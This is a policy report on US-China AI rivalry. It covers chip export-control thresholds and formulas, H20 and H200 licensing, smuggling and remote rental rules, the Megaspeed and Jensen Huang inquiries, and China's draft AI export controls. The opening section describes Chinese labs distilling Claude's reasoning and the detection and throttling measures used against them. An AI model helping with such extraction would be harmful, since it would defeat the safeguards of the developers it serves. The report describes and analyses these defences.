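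A listing would do little to stop the copying. Zhipu was already on the list in June 2026, when, according to Anthropic, Zhipu was collecting Claude's reasoning. Using the same sanctions that the State Department imposed on Ding's company would raise the legal question again, because the law behind them applies only to the theft of trade secrets.

Companies can act sooner by checking who their customers are. Anthropic requires some suspicious accounts to prove their identity and bans those that do not. It also uses software to look for large numbers of similar requests spread across linked accounts. Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, but they work less well against stolen accounts or resellers that look like legitimate businesses. Strict checks on everyone would also put off honest customers.

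No single company sees all of a campaign that uses several companies' models, so the White House and the September advisory both called for more information sharing. Anthropic already passes technical warnings to other laboratories and cloud providers. SecureWorld notes that competing companies have no established system for this, and that the agencies did not say who should run one or what legal protection its members would have. In October, members of Congress from both parties proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, develop guidance on distillation (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

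The agencies also recommended giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, because a distiller who knew could move to another account. But heavy use by an ordinary business can look much like distillation, and The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way to find out. Anthropic had already apologised in June for giving Fable 5 safeguards that users could not see, a choice it called "the wrong tradeoff".

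Since then Anthropic has openly tightened its interface, for example by preventing many customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation to expose Claude's reasoning. According to EconoTimes, the company reported in October that distillers could now collect 90% to 99% less data, and that its filters might wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. These figures cover only the distillation that Anthropic can detect.

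If the defences work as well as that, Chinese progress should slow to the extent that it depended on distillation. In late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported delays at DeepSeek and the late arrival of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But the United States had also introduced a rule that month to restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, so the delays do not show whether the rule or the distillation defences mattered more. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to chips overseas.

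## How US export controls on AI chips work

An American company needs a US government licence to sell its best AI chips to China, and so does a foreign factory that makes such chips with American tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten the rules several times since 2022, and Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its chips to comply.

### Who needs a licence

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, its destination and the buyer. The Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods, lists AI chips under entry 3A090. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to China and several dozen other countries. Since 2023 they have also needed one to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to its data centre in Malaysia.

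BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments and follows a published policy for each kind of sale. Under a "presumption of denial", it normally refuses the sale but can make exceptions. A "case-by-case review" gives it more freedom to approve. BIS also chairs the committee that settles disagreements between the departments. This lets it influence the outcome, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026).

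TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes most Nvidia chips at its factories in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to these chips. It applies to a chip made abroad with American technology, software or equipment if the chip is powerful enough to be on the control list and is going to a destination or buyer the rule covers. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule reaches nearly all AI chips. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 10% to 25%.

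In 2020 BIS applied a version of the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. The rule required any manufacturer using American technology to get a licence before making chips for Huawei. But a manufacturer can comply only if it knows who the chips are for. Huawei obtained processors for its Ascend AI chips by having other design companies order them from TSMC.

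### The Entity List

The Entity List restricts exports to particular buyers. A committee of officials from several departments can add a foreign organisation if specific facts suggest that it threatens American security or foreign policy. The committee adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them.

Each entry on the Entity List has its own licensing terms. For SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, BIS applies a presumption of denying licenses only to technology used to make the most advanced chips, and considers other sales case by case. A listing does not freeze a company's assets or stop it from doing business. Zhipu, for example, has raised billions of dollars while on the list.

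The list covers only the organisations it names, so a company may be able to avoid it by reorganising. In 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed buying American technology. A September 2025 rule would have extended the list to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. BIS then listed no more Chinese companies for about a year. On 23 November 2026 it added seven entities, several of them tied to Alibaba or to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore.

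### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the thresholds with two formulas. The first gives a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip could perform each second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits in each number it multiplies. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

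The second formula gives its performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Its area, in square millimetres, counts only if the factory used modern, three-dimensional transistors. A data-centre chip is on the control list if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
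| More powerful | 4,800 or more | Any |
| More powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The 2023 rule let companies sell data-centre chips in the less powerful group without a licence if they notified BIS and it did not object. Chips for gaming or workstations are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

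Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, its leading AI chip of 2022, gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, which skips half of the multiplications. The rule requires the figure without it, which is 1,979 trillion. Datasheets already count each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so the calculation is

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

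The same method gives the results for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, and the H200, a later version of the H100 with better memory.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
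| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| On the control list under the 2023 thresholds? | Yes | No | Yes |

The H20's TPP was 2,368, below the 2,400 threshold. Because it was above 1,600, the chip also needed a performance density below 3.2. Performance density is TPP divided by die area, so the die had to be larger than 740 mm² (2,368 ÷ 3.2). Nvidia met this requirement by using the H100's large die with fewer working cores.

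The H20 had only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory was faster. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer more than processing power does. The H20 was therefore much better at running models than at training them, but the 2023 formulas did not measure memory speed.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

When it introduced the controls in October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster and more accurate. It also cited weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. The first version covered chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992, met both conditions. Nvidia reduced the connection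 speed of the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

The 2023 rule closed this gap by dropping the connection test. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS wanted to cover chips that fell below the old limits but were still useful for training. The density test covered smaller chips, which a company could otherwise combine to do the work of a large one. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It did something similar in September 2026 with the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation chip that can also do AI work. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent may have ordered up to three million RTX Pro 5500s.

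### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to stop China from obtaining computing power through other countries. It divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and other adversaries could expect to be refused. Most countries were in between, and each could import only a limited amount of computing power, normally 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

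In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. BIS said the rule burdened companies and stifled innovation, and some foreign governments had objected to being in the middle group. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, when it introduced a narrower one on chips in foreign data centres.

### The H20 and a share of the revenue

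BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 now needed a licence because of its memory and connection speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump, the administration said it would approve sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling Nvidia's fourth-best chip to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

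Under the deal, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD were to give the government 15% of the revenue from their licensed chips. This may be illegal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids BIS to charge for licences. The deal also makes the security argument for the controls harder to believe, because a payment to the Treasury does not reduce a chip's military value.

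### The opening to the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, if the US government received a 25% share. He argued that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders and that the chips are not for military use. It must also name any remote users linked to China or seven other places, including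 Russia and Iran, and have an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment.

For each type of chip, the rule also limits the computing power exported to China to half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. China can therefore receive at most a third of the two countries' combined total. News reports often described the limit as half of all production, which would be considerably more.

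The 25% payment is a tariff imposed by a presidential proclamation of the same week, not by the BIS rule. It applies to imports of certain advanced chips unless they are for use in the United States. The H200s must travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing, so Nvidia pays the tariff before sending them on to China. Because the tariff is on imports, it avoids the wording of the ban on export taxes. But it mainly affects chips that are about to leave the country, so a court might still treat it as an export tax. In November 2026 senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees opened an investigation into the arrangement.

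Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were slow to begin. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported in February that there had been none. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "very few" shipments, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August.

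BIS approved far more chip sales to China than took place. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports House Foreign Affairs Committee figures, released in November, showing that BIS approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026. According to Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026), the companies had applied for 3.4 million, and many of the approved chips never shipped. Alibaba applied for almost 950,000 and was approved for 75,000, while Tencent was approved for all 150,000 it requested.

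On 17 November Colette Kress, who was briefly running Nvidia in Huang's absence, said the company had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October. At about $27,000 each, the price reported for H200s in China, that is roughly 90,000 chips. Another 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import. Those would be worth about $16 billion, so either Nvidia did not count most of them as sales in that quarter or the estimate is too high.

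Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also described a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Chinese companies had applied for 3.4 million chips in six months, so the shortage probably reflects Beijing's restrictions more than a lack of interest.

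### Bills that would give Congress a say

Congress does not vote on individual chip licences. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act to change that. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the bill would require the government to notify Congress before licensing chips at least as capable as the H20 for sale to adversaries. Lawmakers would then have 30 days to object, as they do with arms sales.

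The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January despite opposition from the White House, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill was still not law in early December. The power might be weaker in practice than it sounds, because a president can veto a resolution blocking an arms sale, and Congress has never stopped a sale by resolution. But with advance notice, lawmakers would at least have known about the 879,000 chips before BIS approved them.

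Congress is also considering proposals to write the 2022 and 2023 thresholds into law, so that BIS could not relax them on its own, and to give American customers the right to buy scarce chips first. All these proposals will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What the controls have achieved

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI compiled public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that in March 2025 the United States had 75% of their combined performance and China had 15%. The database covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have become more secretive, so China's true share may be larger. The United States would probably have led even without the controls, because its companies spend far more on data centres.

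Estimates of Huawei's production differ by a factor of four. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, while SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, put the figure at about 800,000. Kessler counted only what Chinese factories could produce. SemiAnalysis also counted chips that Huawei assembled from processors TSMC had already made. Once Huawei uses up that stock, its output will depend on Chinese factories and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. Beijing has reportedly pressed Washington to relax this restriction, which suggests that the restriction limits Chinese production.

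Huawei's published figures for the Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, give a TPP of about 12,000. The H200's is about a third higher. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, told Lutnick in a letter that H200s were "generations beyond" what China could make (Moolenaar (2025)). That is an exaggeration in terms of TPP, though the H200 also has faster memory and better software.

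The number of chips matters more. If all 879,000 licensed chips had been H200s, their combined TPP would have been

879,000 × 15,832 ≈ 13.9 billion

Kessler estimates Huawei's 2025 output at about 2.4 billion, and SemiAnalysis estimates it at no more than 9.6 billion. The chips that BIS approved in six months could therefore have added more computing power than Huawei did in a year. The roughly 90,000 of them that Nvidia sold in the autumn quarter would add only 1.4 billion.

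Chinese developers say that a shortage of advanced chips limits them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American companies could devote far more computing power to research, while serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. When DeepSeek released V3.2, it said the model had less world knowledge than its leading competitors because it was trained with less computing power. These companies also tried to buy millions of H200s, which they would hardly have done if Chinese chips had met their needs. This suggests that the shortage is more than a convenient excuse for weaker models.

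### A longer lead or a stronger competitor

Supporters of the controls argue that selling China chips gives up America's clearest advantage. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress in January that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). In December 2025, Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared Huawei's product plans with Nvidia's and estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output. Such forecasts depend on plans that either company may change.

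Opponents such as Huang reply that the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from competition. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that the first H200s, which arrived in August, came too late because domestic chips already dominated the market. Chinese companies are also equipping more factories. The Congressional Research Service found that China's imports of chipmaking machines rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025. Direct American exports of these machines to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025, so suppliers in other countries gained most of this business.

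The figures on chips and the companies' own statements are good evidence that the controls have left Chinese laboratories with less computing power. Chinese chipmakers have just as clearly grown, but it is much harder to tell how much of that growth the controls caused. China adopted a plan in 2014 to lead every part of the chip industry by 2030, years before the United States restricted AI chips. The controls probably sped up the growth by giving private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent a reason to buy Chinese chips they would otherwise have avoided.

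The effect on AI models is less certain. Without the controls, Chinese models might trail American ones by less, but Chinese laboratories rented computing power abroad, had older American chips and, by American accounts, distilled American models.

The decision to allow H200 sales to China partly tested Trump's claim that sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips. The US government approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips, but the Chinese government let in only a small number. US permission alone therefore did not make China dependent on American chips, and too few were sold to show how a fully open market would affect Huawei.

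## Chip smuggling and rented computing outside China

A Chinese company can get around American export controls on chips in two ways. Someone can ship the chips to China without a licence, which is smuggling and a crime under American law. Or the company can rent chips that stay in another country, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. News reports often conflate the two, partly because investigators suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of smuggling chips into China while it openly rented out chips elsewhere.

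### How many chips smugglers send to China

Nobody can count smuggled chips, so estimates start from the cases that come to light. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. They worked from press reports and other public evidence, and had to judge how much of the trade such evidence misses. If all 140,000 had been H100s, their total processing performance (TPP) would have been

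140,000 × 15,832 ≈ 2.2 billion

That is close to Kessler's estimate of everything Huawei made in 2025. At the bottom of the range, smuggling would have added only about 7% of that amount. The range is therefore good evidence that smuggling happens on a commercial scale, but not of how much it helps Chinese laboratories.

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Justice Department said that Hsu and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. It announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump agreed to let China buy H200s under licence. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over about 400 older A100 chips that allegedly reached China through other countries.

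Hsu's case involved roughly 6,000 chips, assuming a price of about $27,000 each. The two cases together come to less than 5% of the median estimate for a single year. Either investigators catch little of the trade or the estimate is too high.

Nvidia long played down the smuggling of its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

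### Why renting was legal

BIS advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, according to a law firm's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore needed a licence for restricted chips in its own Malaysian data centre but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. For the same reason, the American allegation that Moonshot acquired servers in Thailand is more serious than an accusation of renting them would be.

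The Wall Street Journal traced one such arrangement in November 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. The seller was Aivres, an American supplier partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Indosat then rented the computing power to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, which could use the chips from China even though it could not have imported them.

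Renting chips outside China leaves the United States with more control than smuggling does, because the data center's owner can cut off a customer and officials can visit the site. But a company that trains a model on rented chips can copy the model to China and will still have it if its access is later cut off.

### The rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on rented computing on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia and a summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer restricted chips when the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters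 there. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule does not ban renting, and BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

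Data centres that share work over a network count as one. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia, at about 36,000 TPP each, would total about seven times the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The same run would have taken about five months on 758 H800s, few enough to stay within the limit. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model like V3, but V3 dates from 2024, and frontier models now need far more computing.

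| Situation | What the rule requires | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for a data centre that will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | A licence, wherever the data centre is | Commercial recommender systems |
| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, even if no Chinese company will use them | Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if the supplier meets reporting requirements |
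| A data centre that already served Chinese companies above the threshold | A licence within 90 days to continue | Commercial recommender systems, though lawyers see questions about how this applies |

Recommender systems choose which products or videos to show a user, and BIS considers them less of a threat. The exemption helps Chinese online retailers and video platforms that run such systems abroad. The same chips can also train a language model, so a data centre that relies on the exemption will need to know how its customer uses them.

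BIS chose the five countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The exemption for American companies gives them an advantage over local competitors, since Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company needs. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other officials. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

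Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported that data centres serving companies in countries such as China and Russia must identify their end users. The rule also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. In practice, anyone with enough restricted chips to cross the threshold must check, because an operator cannot otherwise know that it has no Chinese customers. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

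The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Only data centres that were already serving Chinese companies get a 90-day delay, which ends on 17 February 2027. Some shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance. Press reports gave different dates. Tang wrote that the rule took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said it would do so in 90 days. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January and could still change the rule.

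Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about past rentals "contestable". An operator who followed the 2009 and 2014 advice had good reason to think that renting to a Chinese company was lawful. A court might also ask how a service that BIS had said was not an export could become an export when the law had not changed.

A bill that the House passed in January 2026 would settle much of that question. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by the New York Republican Michael Lawler, would amend the 2018 export control law to cover remote access. The BIS rule restricts the export of chips or a later change in who uses them, so it does not seem to reach a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States. The bill could let BIS restrict such rentals, but it sets no threshold and names no countries, so BIS would still have to write the details. BIS can withdraw its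 own rule, as it did the AI Diffusion Rule, but only Congress could repeal the law. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it by early January.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips, kept them in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and rented computing power to Chinese companies. It faces accusations that some of the chips went on to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That figure indicates the scale of the business but doesn't measure how many chips may have reached China.

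Tang summarises the Commerce and Justice departments' joint account of the investigation. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites. They also interviewed its former head, the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on to other places. Malaysia is making its own inquiries.

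None of this establishes that Megaspeed broke the law. The joint statement itself refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not put entities tied to Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had acted late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new remote-access rule.

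### The inquiry into Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang. He was away for 11 days, according to Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*. The company reinstated him after a push from Trump, who said there were no national security concerns. ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026) reports that American officials believe Alice Huang is a Chinese spy. No court has tested that belief.

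Two House committees questioned Huang under oath for more than 11 hours on 1 December. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how it had vetted the company or why it had stopped the sales. He said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance. The committee counted 138 uses of "I do not recall". Huang had lost his job over Megaspeed and had had 27 days to prepare, so his not knowing these details is harder to explain than it would be for another customer of such a large company.

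The committee's summaries come from the Republican chairmen who led the questioning, and they are not always consistent. The summary from the night of the interview says that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to Jensen Huang's phone and computer in China at least once. Three days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) says only that she "could have had access". Even the weaker version describes a serious lapse by someone with his knowledge of American chips, but it is not evidence that she took anything.

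Huang denies giving her confidential information. In his written evidence to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that he had not believed she was a spy and that the government had never briefed him about her. He also had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, but he acknowledged that recent reports raised questions and promised to cooperate with investigators. He told the House committees that federal investigators had not questioned anyone at Nvidia over his situation.

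Congress is also examining the administration. At the Senate hearing, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren asked why Huang had been able to put profit before security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Lutnick is due to answer questions on 17 December, and the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come.

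### Relying on the seller

The government depends on Nvidia to check its customers because it cannot inspect every sale. Nvidia knows who orders its chips and has staff who look for warning signs. But it also earns money from each sale, and Huang disagrees with the policy he has to apply. He told the House committees that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, though he accepts that the government decides.

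His defence of Nvidia depends on what the company believed. He wrote that, as far as he knew, it had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting" them. American export rules set a stricter test, under which a company counts as knowing about diversion if it was aware that diversion was highly probable or deliberately avoided the facts. This gives companies a reason to ask customers questions, but prosecutors may struggle to prove that a company deliberately avoided asking.

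In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia stopped selling a month after the government asked for its records. The timing suggests that the government's inquiry, more than Nvidia's own checks, ended the sales. Yet Commerce had been investigating since 2024, and the public account does not show whether it had warned Nvidia before requesting the records. If it had not, Nvidia was screening Megaspeed without the most important information about it.

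Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, and has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. Huang now says no company can stop smuggling alone. Some senators want the Commerce Department to track chips itself, which would make the government less dependent on what a seller chooses to look for. The November rule instead relies mostly on data-centre operators to investigate their own customers. BIS will need people in the region to check the results, but in 2025 it had only one export control officer covering Southeast Asia.

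## China's own controls and countermeasures

China withholds technology too, but its strongest leverage has been in raw materials, because American factories depend on metals that China refines. In October 2026 it proposed controlling exports of its most advanced AI. It has also kept its own companies from buying many of the chips that Washington allows American firms to sell them.

### The draft list of October 2026

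On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The draft adds 14 prohibited technologies and 26 restricted ones, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI accounts for 23 of the 40, and the rest are in solar power and biomedicine. The table gives the main AI items, mostly from the translation of the annex in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026).

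| Technology | What the draft covers | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | At least 10²⁶ operations in training, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations | Licence |
| Advanced agents | At least 20 steps in a task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools | Licence |
| AI chips | Designs at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging | Licence |
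| Computing clusters | The technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Licence |
| Models trained on "core data" | Any size | Ban |
| Agents for defence, core government work and critical infrastructure | Core technology | Ban |

China's Data Security Law defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's lives or major public interests. This broad definition gives officials a lot of discretion in applying the ban.

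The computing threshold is high. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total was roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or about a thirtieth of the threshold. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit. The ranking test might catch few models at present, since no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten in early December, but a model could qualify through another evaluation.

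The US AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration withdrew, used the same threshold as the Chinese draft. It would have required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but it did not cover open-weight models. The Chinese draft covers new open releases, though the ministry lists them among the cases for automatic licensing.

Under the draft, a Chinese company could still offer a restricted model to foreigners through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the company keeps the parameters. It would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's computers, where the customer might copy it. The licence could be automatic if the company uses its own cloud servers abroad. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

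The ministries took comments until 15 November, but companies immediately had to register before exporting a listed technology, a requirement that lasts until a final catalogue takes effect. Registration is not a licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the requirement did not keep the strongest Chinese model from foreign users.

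The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Revisions are common, but this one is unusually large. By comparison, the December 2023 revision added four items and deleted 34, according to the American law firm Covington (2023).

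The ministry had considered going further. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington research institute, describes a proposal for simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. It sees a conflict in Beijing between wanting Chinese models to spread widely and worrying about what they can do in a cyberattack. The October draft mostly favours spreading them.

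### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets used in cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, a larger share than the United States has of any input to AI except advanced chips and the software for designing them.

China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals in April 2025, two days after Trump announced broad new tariffs. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May. That month the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. After negotiators met in London in June, China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July.

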